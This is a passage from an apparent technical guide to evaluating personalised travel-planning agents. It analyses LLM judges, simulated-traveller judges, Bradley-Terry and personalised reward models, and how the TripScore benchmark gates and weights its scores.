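The confident verdicts were clearly more accurate, but there were few of them. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 194 comparisons, so if only 12% of verdicts are usable, the evaluator would have to collect more than 1,600.

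The remaining verdicts are also unrepresentative. When Dong and colleagues removed everything except religion from the PRISM profiles, GPT-4 was still confident about 92 answers, compared with 120 before, and it was right about 88% of them. It can't have learned much about those users from their religion alone. Dong and colleagues suggest that one of the two answers was often so much better that the user's identity hardly mattered.

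When comparing travel plans, a judge might be confident if one plan spends half of each day on a bus, but unsure whether Ana would prefer three stops or seven. Keeping only the confident verdicts would remove many of the comparisons that test personalisation. The OpinionQA result is more encouraging, as the number of confident verdicts fell from 480 to 10 when the judge was given only the respondent's religion. So GPT-4 could sometimes detect that it had too little information, at least when neither answer was better in itself.

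A confidence threshold that works for one model can be useless for another. On PRISM, Llama 3 rated itself confident on about three-quarters of the items and was right on 75% of those. On OpinionQA, GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when it was confident than when it wasn't. An evaluator therefore needs to set the threshold separately for each judge, using choices that travellers made for themselves, and publish the share of verdicts kept. The discarded pairs are good ones to show to travellers, since the judge was least confident about them.

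These models are more than two years old, and newer ones may guess better. The *TripScore* comparison used models from 2025 and 2026 and found agreement of 54% to 60%, but it isn't a replication because its judges predicted the specialists' majority verdict, not the user's own choice. Plans for a whole trip are also harder to compare than two short answers. A proper replication would give current models profiles of real travellers and compare the models' judgments with those travellers' choices. Better reasoning should help a model use the facts in a profile, but it can't supply facts missing from the profile.

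### Reading the agreement figures

Two travel papers report encouraging agreement between an LLM judge and human raters. In *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, three people and GPT-4o rated the same 100 plans from 1 to 5. The average weighted kappa between the human and LLM ratings was 0.82. Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 5:

weighted κ = 1 − (average difference between the raters ÷ average difference expected by chance)

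The researchers designed the plans to vary in how personalised they were, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. If the marks were spread evenly from 1 to 5, two raters marking at random would differ by 1.6 points on average. A kappa of 0.82 would then mean that the judge and a human rater differed by about 0.3 points on average.

Suppose the judge is just as accurate, but all the plans deserve a 3 or a 4, as might happen when comparing several good agents. Random marks would differ by only 0.5 points, so the same difference of 0.3 points would give a kappa of about 0.41. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o can separate a generic plan from a heavily tailored one, but it provides much less evidence that GPT-4o can rank two plans that both use the profile, which is the more common problem for developers.

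In *GroupTravelBench*, three annotators scored 100 conversations using the LLM judge's rubric. The judge's scores differed from an individual annotator's by 0.77 points on average, while the annotators' scores differed from their median by an average of 0.62. The researchers conclude that the judge adds only 0.15 points to the disagreement that already exists between people.

Those two figures measure different things, but a fairer comparison favours the judge. Suppose three annotators give a conversation 2, 3 and 5. The median is 3, and their marks are 1, 0 and 2 away from it, an average of 1. No judge could get a lower average error, because the median is the mark with the smallest average distance from all three. So 0.62 is the lowest error any judge could have achieved in this test.

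The differences between annotators are larger. In the example, they are 1, 2 and 3, so their average is 2, twice the average distance from the median. This ratio holds for any three marks, so two annotators in the study must have differed by about 1.24 points on average. The judge was closer to a typical annotator than the annotators were to one another.

However, a judge can have a small average error without telling good work from bad. If most conversations deserved a 4, a judge that gave everything a 4 would score well. The researchers could rule this out by reporting the error of such a constant judge, or how well the LLM judge's ranking matched the human one. The annotators were assessing things like tool use, invented facts and conflict handling. Nobody could ask the travellers whether the plan suited them, because they were simulated.

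### Judges that play the traveller

Some qualities of a trip are hard to see in a list of stops. A plan may satisfy every request but still exhaust the traveller. In *Trip+*, Chen and colleagues try to detect such problems by having a language model play the traveller and go through the itinerary one activity at a time.

The simulator receives the traveller's profile and requests, the weather and other local conditions, and a timeline with the duration and cost of each visit, meal and journey. It gives scores from 1 to 5, with short reasons, for physical comfort, environmental comfort, schedule comfort, budget comfort and how well the plan meets the traveller's preferences. For physical comfort, a 5 means easy movement and plenty of rest, a 3 means acceptable but visibly tiring, and a 1 means a severe burden or a clear conflict with the traveller's mobility. The simulator leaves out any dimension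 for which there is no evidence.

The marks are then averaged and converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (average mark − 1) ÷ 4

Four small models, from the Qwen, Claude, Gemini and GPT families, play the traveller separately, and the final score is the median of their scores. This limits the influence of any one model but doesn't avoid self-preference completely, because one of the judges, Qwen3.6-27B, was also among the 18 models tested.

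GPT-5.4's plans scored highest, at 0.518, and DeepSeek-V3.2's scored lowest, at 0.476. On the original scale, these are average marks of 3.07 and 2.90, a difference of only 0.17 points. The same models' feasibility scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.88. Either all 18 models produce similarly tiring trips, or the simulated traveller gives nearly every trip a mark close to 3.

The more detailed results leave both explanations open. In the valid plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the simulation found fatigue in 97% and uncomfortable exposure to weather or other conditions in 95%. These plans may have been exhausting, since language models tend to fill the day. But a test that finds fatigue in almost every plan is little help to a developer choosing between them. Running the simulation on trips that real travellers had described as restful would be more informative.

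Plans can also score low on feasibility but high on comfort. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the lowest feasibility score, at 0.43, but the fourth-highest score from the simulated travellers, possibly because a plan with missing meals or journeys has less in it to tire anyone. An evaluator should therefore simulate only plans that have passed the feasibility checks.

Chen and colleagues examined the simulator's reliability. The four judges' rankings of the 18 models had an average correlation of 0.65, and Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently raters score the same things, was 0.83. Human reviewers also checked the reasons for the marks on 1,825 activities from 50 itineraries, and found 93% of the marks and reasons consistent with the profile, the itinerary and the rubric.

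These checks show that the simulator follows its instructions fairly well. They can't show that it resembles a traveller, because the reviewers hadn't taken the trips either. All four judges also read the same profile and rubric, so they could agree on the same wrong idea of what tires people. For example, the rubric lists dense sequences of activities as evidence of poor schedule comfort, but Ben asked for seven stops a day. A simulator that relies on a general idea of comfort instead of his profile will mark the plan down when it should mark it up.

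Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can't have real physical or emotional experiences, and they say that the simulation should never replace feedback from people. It may still predict that feedback, and a diary study could test whether it does:

1. **Simulate before departure.** The evaluator runs the simulation on each person's actual itinerary and stores the marks before the trip starts.
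2. **Collect marks during the trip.** After each activity, the traveller rates the same five kinds of comfort and satisfaction on a phone. With 100 travellers and a dozen activities each, this would give 1,200 ratings to compare with the simulation.
3. **Compare activities within each trip.** The simulator should identify which parts of Ana's own trip she found most tiring. This avoids the problem that one person's 3 may be another's 4.
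4. **Swap the profiles.** The evaluator runs Ana's itinerary again with Ben's profile. If those marks predict her diary equally well, the simulator is modelling a generic traveller.
5. **Compare with a simple formula.** Hours on foot, number of journeys and time since the last rest might predict tiredness just as well, at almost no cost. The simulation is worth running only if it does better.
6. **Look at what people skip.** Tired travellers abandon plans, so the missing diary entries matter too. If Ana goes back to the hotel instead of visiting the fourth sight, the simulator should already have given that part of the day a low mark.

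The study should also include several people with nearly identical profiles. Real travellers will differ in ways their profiles don't explain, and one may enjoy the climb to a viewpoint that another resents. If the simulator gives them all the same mark, it may predict the group's average well, but an evaluator shouldn't use it to decide which of two plans suits a particular traveller.

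## Training a reward model on preferences

A reward model learns from recorded choices between pairs of plans, whereas an LLM judge relies on a rubric and its existing associations with a good trip. A small reward model can score thousands of plans with very little compute. The meaning of its scores depends on who made the choices and which plans the researchers paired.

### From choices to scores

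Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from pairwise comparisons. It gives each plan a score, *r*, and converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

σ is the logistic function. Two plans with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A plan that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and a plan that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these probabilities, and a score of 3.2 on its own doesn't show whether a plan is good.

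For each recorded choice, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen plan one point above the rejected plan and 1.31 when it scores it one point below, so the model's parameters change more in the second case.

Suppose many travellers send the same request for three days in Lisbon, and 60% prefer Plan P while 40% prefer Plan Q. The average loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.6, so the gap is log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. The model gives Plan P this lead for every traveller, so it always ranks the plans correctly for Ben, who prefers P, and incorrectly for Ana, who prefers Q. Training on choices from another million travellers with the same 60/40 split wouldn't change that. The model's average loss is 0.673, only slightly lower than the 0.693 of a model that scores the two plans equally.

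The same gap would result if every traveller were undecided and picked Plan P six times in ten. A reward model trained on pooled data therefore can't distinguish disagreement between travellers from each traveller's own indecision.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses a guessing game to show how much it helps to know the user. In the Lisbon example, a player who must bet on the same plan for everyone wins 60% of the time, while a player who knows each traveller's taste always wins. The paper also notes that a pooled model predicts the average opinion of the people who supplied the data, which is useful only if they resemble the system's future users.

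### A reward model for whole itineraries

Dev and colleagues used a simple model of this kind in their travel-app study. It scores each itinerary as a weighted sum of about 20 features, such as the popularity of the places, variety of categories, travel and waiting time, and balance between days. They fitted the weights to 2,519 choices made by 17 annotators.

The model predicted 66.5% of choices it hadn't seen in training. The number of stops alone predicted 52.2%, hardly better than guessing. But stops may still matter a great deal, because if some travellers want more of them and others want fewer, the effects cancel out in the average. The model therefore lets the weight on stops depend on the pace the traveller asked for. It uses no other personal history.

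More comparisons would probably not have improved the reward model much. Its ranking accuracy, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, rose from 0.628 with 100 comparisons to 0.719 with 1,209, but gained only another 0.007 with 2,015. The researchers conclude that the model needs richer features rather than more data.

Dev and colleagues also built the model so that more travel time can never raise a plan's score and more variety can never lower it. These assumptions are sensible for most people, but they stop the model from learning that some travellers would be happy to spend all three days looking at tiles.

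### What TripTailor's reward model learns

In *TripTailor*, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using the Bradley-Terry loss. Each training pair starts with a request that a language model wrote from a real itinerary, and that itinerary is the positive example. The negative example is the itinerary behind another request with similar wording and the same departure city, destination and duration.

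For example, one request might be for three days in Lisbon with tiles, a river cruise and seafood on a €600 budget, and its nearest neighbour might be for tiles, viewpoints and grilled fish on a €750 budget. The model learns to score the cruise itinerary higher for the cruise request.

No traveller chose between these itineraries. Somebody who wanted tiles and seafood might well prefer the one with the viewpoints, but the training data would still label the cruise itinerary as better. The model therefore learns to match each request to its source rather than to predict what a traveller would like.

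The pairs also provide little training in judging general quality. Every training itinerary is the positive example for its own request, and many must also be negative examples for similar requests. A model that gave excellent itineraries high scores regardless of the request would therefore be wrong whenever they appeared as negative examples. It can do better by checking whether details such as the hotel class, meal prices and total cost match the request. A plan should match on these points, but a model could be very good at checking them and still be unable to predict which of two matching plans Ana would enjoy more.

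Another weakness is that the reward model is trained only on pairs of real itineraries. The benchmark uses it to compare a real itinerary with an agent's plan, which may have long detours or invented restaurants. Its scores for agents' plans are less trustworthy because its training data included none. Better training data would include people's choices between several agents' plans for the same request.

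### Two evaluators with opposite rankings

*TripTailor*'s LLM judge and reward model rank GPT-4o and o1-mini in opposite orders. The LLM judge rated GPT-4o's plan above the human-made itinerary in 12.9% of cases and o1-mini's in 23.2%. With the reward model, the figures were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 12.4% for o1-mini. Each model planned for 703 requests, so a gap of ten points is about five times its standard error, and chance can't explain the reversal.

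The evaluators also disagree about the effect of a trip's length:

| Share of plans preferred to the real itinerary | LLM judge, 2–3 days | LLM judge, 4–7 days | Reward model, 2–3 days | Reward model, 4–7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 26.4% |
| o1-mini | 29.1% | 17.2% | 9.6% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 24.6% |

The LLM judge scores these agents lower on longer trips, while the reward model scores them higher. The two evaluators roughly agree on which systems are weak, and their rankings of all ten systems in the study have a correlation of 0.64. They disagree most about the strongest agents, which are the ones a developer would want to use them to choose between.

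Several things could explain the reversal. More than a quarter of o1-mini's plans repeated a restaurant, compared with 1.4% of GPT-4o's, and o1-mini also listed far more places that weren't in the database. The reward model was trained on real itineraries that had passed quality checks, so it may give low scores to plans that don't resemble them. The LLM judge couldn't look up restaurants and may have given o1-mini credit for attractive descriptions of ones that didn't exist.

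Writing style is another possible explanation. A language model had rewritten the real itineraries, and if its style was close to GPT-4o's, GPT-4o's plans would look more like the positive examples. Training the reward model also involved a limit of 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. If the same limit applied during testing, the model may have missed the end of some long plans, which could help explain the results for longer trips.

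GPT-4o was one of the two LLM judges, so a bias towards its own plans would have raised its score with the judges and can't explain why that score was lower. Closer attention to prices can't explain the reward model's preference for GPT-4o either, because o1-mini kept to the meal prices and the budget slightly more often.

Shen and colleagues compared the LLM judge and the reward model with human rankings of 100 plans by GPT-4o, o1-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Their percentages imply that people preferred 21 of the plans to the real itinerary. The LLM judge identified 13 of these and wrongly added 5 others, while the reward model identified 11 and wrongly added 8. The LLM judge therefore agreed with people on 87 plans and the reward model on 82, compared with 79 for an evaluator that always chose the real itinerary. With so few plans, this is weak evidence that the LLM judge is more accurate, and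 the results don't show how each evaluator did on GPT-4o and o1-mini separately.

Asking people to choose between GPT-4o's and o1-mini's plans for the same request, without showing them the real itinerary, would settle which ranking is right. About 200 choices would be enough to detect a 60% win rate. To find out why the rankings disagree, the researchers could change one feature of the plans at a time and score them again. For example, they could replace the invented restaurants with real ones, or put both plans in the same format. If the reward model then stopped scoring GPT-4o's plans higher, that feature would explain the earlier scores.

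The disagreement between the two evaluators is harder to see in later studies that use the *TripTailor* benchmark. *TourPlanner* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30.2% of its best system's plans satisfied the rules and surpassed the real itinerary, but its main results don't separate the two evaluators. The paper acknowledges that it mostly adopts earlier reward methods, and calls for future ones to reflect users' preferences more closely. *TriFlow* reports that 97.7% of its plans passed all of the benchmark's rules, but not what share surpassed the real itinerary.

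### Making a reward model personal

A reward model needs information that distinguishes Ana from Ben to score plans differently for them. The simplest way to provide it is to add a profile or past choices to the input. *P-GenRM* (2026), for instance, describes a model that infers a persona for each user and a set of qualities to score, such as depth, structure or openness. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) divides each user's choices into two sets, using one to infer preferences and the other for the personalised scores. Persona sparsity limits both approaches.

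Another method gives each user a set of weights, often called a user vector. The model computes several base scores for a plan, which are the same for everyone, and then weights them differently for each user:

*r*ᵤ(plan) = *w*ᵤ₁ × *b*₁(plan) + *w*ᵤ₂ × *b*₂(plan) + … + *w*ᵤₖ × *b*ₖ(plan)

Suppose each plan has two base scores, one for variety and one for calm. Plan P gets 0.9 for variety and 0.2 for calm, and Plan Q gets 0.3 and 0.9. Ben's weights are 3 for variety and 1 for calm, so P scores 2.9 and Q scores 1.8. The gap of 1.1 means a 75% chance that Ben prefers P. Ana's weights are 1 for variety and 3 for calm, so P scores 1.5 and Q scores 3.0, and the chance that she prefers P is 18%.

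In practice, the base scores are usually learned in training and don't have such clear names. *LoRe* (2025) learns them from many users, then keeps them fixed when a new user arrives, so a few comparisons may be enough to estimate that person's weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses a similar method but assumes that several people have judged each request in the training data. Travel data of that kind takes a lot of work to collect, because each traveller would have to read plans for other people's trips.

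A mixture model treats each user as a blend of a few types, such as 80% "slow traveller" and 20% "sightseer". This needs little data from Ana if she resembles one of the types, but no blend can represent a taste that none of the types has. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) show this in an extreme case, using artificial users with opposing tastes and a model with only one base score. When weights had to be positive, as they do in *LoRe*, every user ranked the answers in the same order and accuracy was 51%. Allowing negative weights raised accuracy to 89%.

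Training a separate model for each user allows the most personalised scores but needs by far the most data.

| Method | What it needs from each user | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Profile or past choices in the input | A description or some recorded choices | The relevant preference is missing |
| Individual weights on shared scores | A handful to a few dozen comparisons | The weights fit accidental choices |
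| Blend of user types | A few comparisons, or a profile that predicts the blend | The user doesn't resemble any type |
| Separate model | A long history | The model gives nearly the same score to everything |

The number of comparisons needed depends on how consistent people are. Suppose there are only two types of traveller, and each chooses the plan typical of their type 80% of the time. Five choices would then identify a traveller's type correctly 94% of the time. If people chose the typical plan only 60% of the time, five choices would identify the type correctly 68% of the time, and 25 choices would raise that only to 85%. Few people plan 25 trips in a year, so an evaluator would need to show each traveller many pairs of plans for the same trip.

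### Whether the personal part helps

Eldagla and colleagues designed their model so that they could measure how much the individual weights contribute. They split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal difference:

*w*ᵤ = *w*(shared) + *δ*ᵤ

After training, the researchers set every *δ*ᵤ, the personal part, to zero and measured accuracy again. They used PRISM and Community Alignment, two collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. On Community Alignment, where the 200 users had a median of 225 comparisons, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result was much the same for the users with the most data.

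The researchers then tried the method on 60 new users, learning only the personal part from a small number of choices:

| Choices from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personalisation made the predictions slightly worse, although with 5 and 25 choices the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. The shared weights did improve on the original reward model, which scored 63.8%.

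To test whether the method was bad at finding personal tastes, Eldagla and colleagues gave two groups of PRISM users artificial, opposite preferences, with 15 comparisons per user. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find strong differences in a small amount of data. The researchers caution that real users may have weaker preferences, or ones that the model can't represent.

This result may not carry over to travel, because Ana and Ben probably disagree more about seven stops a day than two people do about a chatbot's answer, and pace is easy to measure. But it is a good reason for evaluators to compare any personalised model with its shared part alone. If the personal weights don't improve predictions of new choices, the model hasn't learned individual taste, however accurate it is overall.

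Training a separate reward model for each user can fail for some users. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, trained reward models for systems that imitate a user's writing, and compared the scores with each text's similarity to what the user had really written. On product reviews, the individual models' scores correlated slightly better with this similarity on average (0.43) than those of one pooled model (0.40). But for 25% of users, the individual model gave almost constant scores and was no help in choosing between texts, which never happened with the pooled model. The study had selected the users with the longest histories, so individual models might do even worse for people with little data.

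An average can hide failures on particular requests too. In the task of writing titles for scholarly papers, the pooled model tended to give worse titles higher scores on 46% of requests, and the individual models did so on 37%. Zhang and He reduced both kinds of failure by having each model also estimate its uncertainty, so that unpredictable examples had less influence on training. This version chose better texts as the number of candidates grew on all five tasks.

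### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of whether reward models recognise individual needs. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture. Each question comes with about five rubric aspects (points the user wants an answer to cover) and a profile made from ten of the user's earlier posts.

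Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, each up to 100 words. The prompt listed the aspects as things the user expected to see for the chosen answer, and as things to avoid for the rejected answer. The rejected answer was meant to be good for somebody else.

In one case, a bored PhD student asks whether to tell their supervisor. The aspects include communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. The chosen answer recommends an honest conversation and a change of method, while the rejected one focuses on making the research more interesting.

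Five annotators rated all 5,660 answers from 1 to 5. Pairs with problems went back for rewriting, 156 in the first round and 26 in the second, until a final reviewer accepted them all. The chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 on coverage of the user's aspects, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, so Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the answers differ only in how well they suit the user is a little too strong.

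These were the results for some of the models, along with the benchmark's estimate of the best possible score:

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| InternLM2 20B reward model | 63.2% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
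| Gemini 3 Flash, shown the aspects | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The best accuracy without the aspects was 75.9%, even though by default the models didn't see the user's profile and had no personal information beyond the question. They could do better than 50% because many of the aspects are things that nearly anyone would want. For example, someone who asks whether to talk to a supervisor probably wants advice about doing so. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote both answers in every pair, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

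The high scores with the aspects show that the task is easy when the input states what the user wants. Inferring this from the profile was much harder. Adding the raw profile to the input made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a second model to predict the aspects from the profile, and gave its predictions to the reward models. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score.

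Profiles gave mixed results even for reward models designed to use them. The researchers tested five training methods in three subject areas. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter base model, but in only 5 with a 3-billion-parameter one, which often did better to begin with.

A benchmark is more useful if its scores predict how well reward models perform in use. To test this, Ma and colleagues used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small language model. An LLM judge given the user's aspects scored the results. The benchmark's ranking of the six models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking at picking answers and 0.37 with their ranking at training. The correlations for two earlier sets of personalised test data were only 0.03 to 0.14.

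Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor on weak evidence. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The benchmark did identify the best model in both uses, InternLM2 7B. But it ranked the smallest InternLM2 model last, at about 54%, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected a model that came second in both uses.

A travel version could use the same design with a better source of labels, the traveller's own choices. After Ana had said what she wanted, the evaluator could have two feasible plans made, one that met her wishes and one that would suit someone else, and ask her to choose. Her choice would also show whether the written wishes matched what she actually liked.

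Accuracy was similar in other tests. In *P-GenRM*, an ordinary fine-tuned reward model with 8 billion parameters predicted 67% of users' choices on one set of chatbot data, and one with 70 billion predicted 71%. On PRISM, both sizes got about 63%. *PersRM-R1* (2025) found that larger models and those that reason before scoring were consistently more accurate. In all three subjects of *Personalized RewardBench*, however, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did worse than the smaller one. Size seems to help on some data and not on others, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a bigger reward model predicts users' choices better.

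### Length, formatting and unfamiliar users

Reward models can learn any feature that separates chosen from rejected examples, even one unrelated to quality. Eldagla and colleagues found an example in the code released with *LoRe*, which stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could get almost every pair right by detecting the brackets. When the researchers put both answers in the same format, its accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%.

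Testing on unseen examples didn't reveal the problem because those examples had the same brackets. A better check is to train a simple classifier on style alone. Ma and colleagues did this with features such as sentence length, punctuation and common function words. Their classifiers identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time, so style carries some information about which answer was chosen. But when the researchers had another model paraphrase all the answers, the six reward models' accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, so the reward models probably weren't relying much on style.

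People don't always prefer longer answers, although length bias in reward models is a common concern. In 66,540 pairs from Community Alignment, people preferred the answer with more words only 50.8% of the time. Training on such data is unlikely to make a reward model favour length. Other data may differ, so an evaluator should still run the same padding test on a reward model as on an LLM judge.

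The results for new users depend on how much they differ from the users in training. In Eldagla and colleagues' experiments, the shared weights worked as well for new people from the same dataset as for the people in training. But weights learned from PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the 63.6% predicted by the original reward model with no extra training. Weights learned from Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5%. The two datasets also contain different kinds of questions, so the difference in users may not be the only cause.

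Dev and colleagues tested their travel model on cities left out of training. Its accuracy averaged 67.6%, ranging from 51.5% to 90.0%. The features therefore transfer fairly well from one American city to another, but the same small group of annotators supplied the choices for both training and testing. To test whether the model works for other travellers, an evaluator would have to leave people as well as cities out of training, and report accuracy separately for groups that the training data barely covers, such as families with small children or travellers who can't manage stairs.

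## Combining the scores and training on them

An evaluator may have several results for each plan, such as the constraints it meets and its scores from a judge and a reward model. The evaluator can report these separately, as a profile, or combine them into one number. The choice matters most when developers train an agent on the result, because the agent learns whatever trade-offs are built into the number.

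### One number or a profile

*Behavior2Trip* reports separate pass rates for commonsense constraints, user preferences and an LLM judge's verdict, along with the share of plans that meet every constraint. A developer can use these to tell whether an agent writes unworkable plans or workable ones that ignore the user. Chen and colleagues likewise needed separate scores to find that language models favour feasible but exhausting trips.

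However, a profile doesn't always settle which agent to use. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 for general quality and 0.5 for fit to the user, and another scores 0.7 for both. Choosing between them means deciding how much weight to give fit. Reinforcement learning requires the same decision, because each plan the agent writes gets a single number, and training makes high-scoring plans more likely. The best course is to publish the profile, the formula for combining the scores, and the total, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

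### Feasibility before quality

With a plain average, an impossible plan can outscore a workable one. For example, a plan might score 0 for feasibility because its main museum is closed that day, but 1 for both quality and fit. Its average is 0.67, while a workable plan with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 averages 0.63.

A feasibility gate prevents this by counting quality only after a plan has passed the basic checks. *TripScore* has such a gate, with two sets of rules:

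| Result | Format score | Commonsense score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on format (such as an invented hotel) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Passes on format, fails on common sense (such as a closed museum) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Passes both | 1 | 1 | 2, plus points for quality and preferences |

The points for quality and preferences can't be negative, so a feasible plan gets at least 2 and an infeasible one at most 0.

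The size of the penalties doesn't affect the order of two feasible plans, but it strongly affects an agent's average. Suppose an agent's feasible plans average 2.9. If one more plan in every hundred fails on format, the agent loses 5.9 points on that plan, or 0.059 on its overall average. To make up for this, its other plans would each have to improve by about 0.06, when general quality is scored only from 0 to 1. Average totals therefore mostly reflect how often an agent's plans are feasible. An evaluator should also publish the share of feasible plans and the average score of those plans alone.

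A mistaken rule does the most damage inside the gate, where a plan that breaks it loses its whole score. *TripScore* sensibly counts repeated attractions under general quality, where they can lower a plan's score by at most 0.07 points. If Ana wants to end every day at the same viewpoint, her plan can still score well.

### How *TripScore* sets its weights

For a feasible plan, the formula is:

total = 2 + *a* × general quality + *b* × preference fit

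General quality is a weighted average of seven scores between 0 and 1. Rules produce five of them, and an LLM produces the other two, which cover famous landmarks and variety. In the minimal requests, the user gave only a destination and duration, and the researchers added preferences. Preference fit for these requests is a weighted average of four rule-based scores. For free-form requests, preference fit is an LLM's rating of how well the plan does what the user asked.

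That makes 13 weights: seven for quality, four for preferences and the two multipliers, *a* and *b*.

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| *General quality* | |
| Between 4 and 10 hours of activities a day | 0.7 |
| Nearby places on the same day | 0.7 |
| Same hotel throughout a city stay | 0.5 |
| Good use of daytime | 0.4 |
| No repeated attractions | 0.2 |
| Variety of attractions | 0.2 |
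| Famous landmarks | 0.1 |
| *Preferences (minimal requests)* | |
| Budget, pace and physical effort | 0.6 each |
| Types of attraction | 0.2 |
| *Multipliers* | |
| General quality (*a*) | 1.0 |
| Preference fit (*b*), minimal requests | 0.1 |
| Preference fit (*b*), free-form requests | 1.4 |

The researchers chose these values by grid search. They listed a few possible values for each weight, such as seven between 0.1 and 1.4 for *b*, and looked for the combination that ranked the most pairs of plans the same way as the majority of their expert panel. A full grid of their values has about 133 million combinations, so a good match could partly be luck. In cross-validation, which tests the weights on pairs left out of the search, the resulting rankings matched the experts' 61.8% of the time. Luck therefore can't have contributed much, though the level of agreement is modest.

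*TripScore* also reports a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same 13 features. It agreed with the experts 58.2% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the grid search. *TripScore* uses the grid search partly because its weights are easy to interpret. But the Bradley-Terry model's 13 weights are also easy to interpret, and it converts the difference between two plans' scores into a probability that one is preferred, which *TripScore*'s totals don't. The two-point difference in agreement matters little because the 95% interval for *TripScore*'s accuracy runs from 53% to 67%.

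### How an impersonal plan can win

The two values of *b* can reverse a verdict. Suppose Plan 1 scores 0.8 for general quality and 0.9 for preference fit, while Plan 2 scores 0.9 and 0.2:

| Weights | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal requests | 2 + 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.89 | 2 + 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.92 |
| Free-form requests | 2 + 0.8 + 1.4 × 0.9 = 4.06 | 2 + 0.9 + 1.4 × 0.2 = 3.18 |

With the minimal-request weights, Plan 2 scores higher even though it ignores most of the traveller's preferences. The plans would tie at *b* = 0.14, so Plan 1 would score well above Plan 2 at 0.4, the next value on the researchers' grid.

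Ben's case is worse. Suppose he asks for packed days and an agent plans eleven hours of activities a day. Satisfying his preference for pace adds at most 0.03 points to the plan's score, while breaking the general rule against days of more than ten hours subtracts 0.25. An agent trained on this score would learn not to give Ben what he asked for.

The most likely reason for the low value is that the preferences weren't real. An earlier version of *TripScore* calls them "randomized". A specialist may well have given little weight to a label such as "light physical effort" and chosen the better all-round trip. The grid also didn't include zero, so the search couldn't have dropped preferences even if they hadn't helped.

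Poor measurement could also produce a low fitted weight. The budget score, for instance, only checks whether the hotel's star rating suits the stated budget. If experts cared about value for money but judged it by something other than star rating, the weight would be low. It would also be low if the competing plans satisfied the preferences about equally well.

The LLM that rates plans for free-form requests considers dates, transport, party size and accommodation as well as pace and types of activity. Part of the high weight of 1.4 for these requests must therefore come from following plain instructions rather than matching personal taste. 1.4 is also the highest value on the grid, so the best value might be higher.

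*TripScore* tests the robustness of its multipliers by scaling *a* and *b* up and down together, and reports little change in agreement with the experts. This result can't support the multipliers, because their ratio stayed at ten to one, and with a fixed ratio the same feasible plan always wins. A useful test would change *b* alone and report how many verdicts reverse. Better still, travellers could compare plans made for their own trips, and the evaluator could fit *b* to their choices.

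### What happens without the LLM ratings

The researchers also ranked the planning systems using only parts of the score, and compared each ranking with the one from the full score. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they agree on half the pairs, as two random rankings would on average.

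| Version of the score | Minimal requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| LLM ratings only | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Everything except preference fit | 0.47 | 0.01 |

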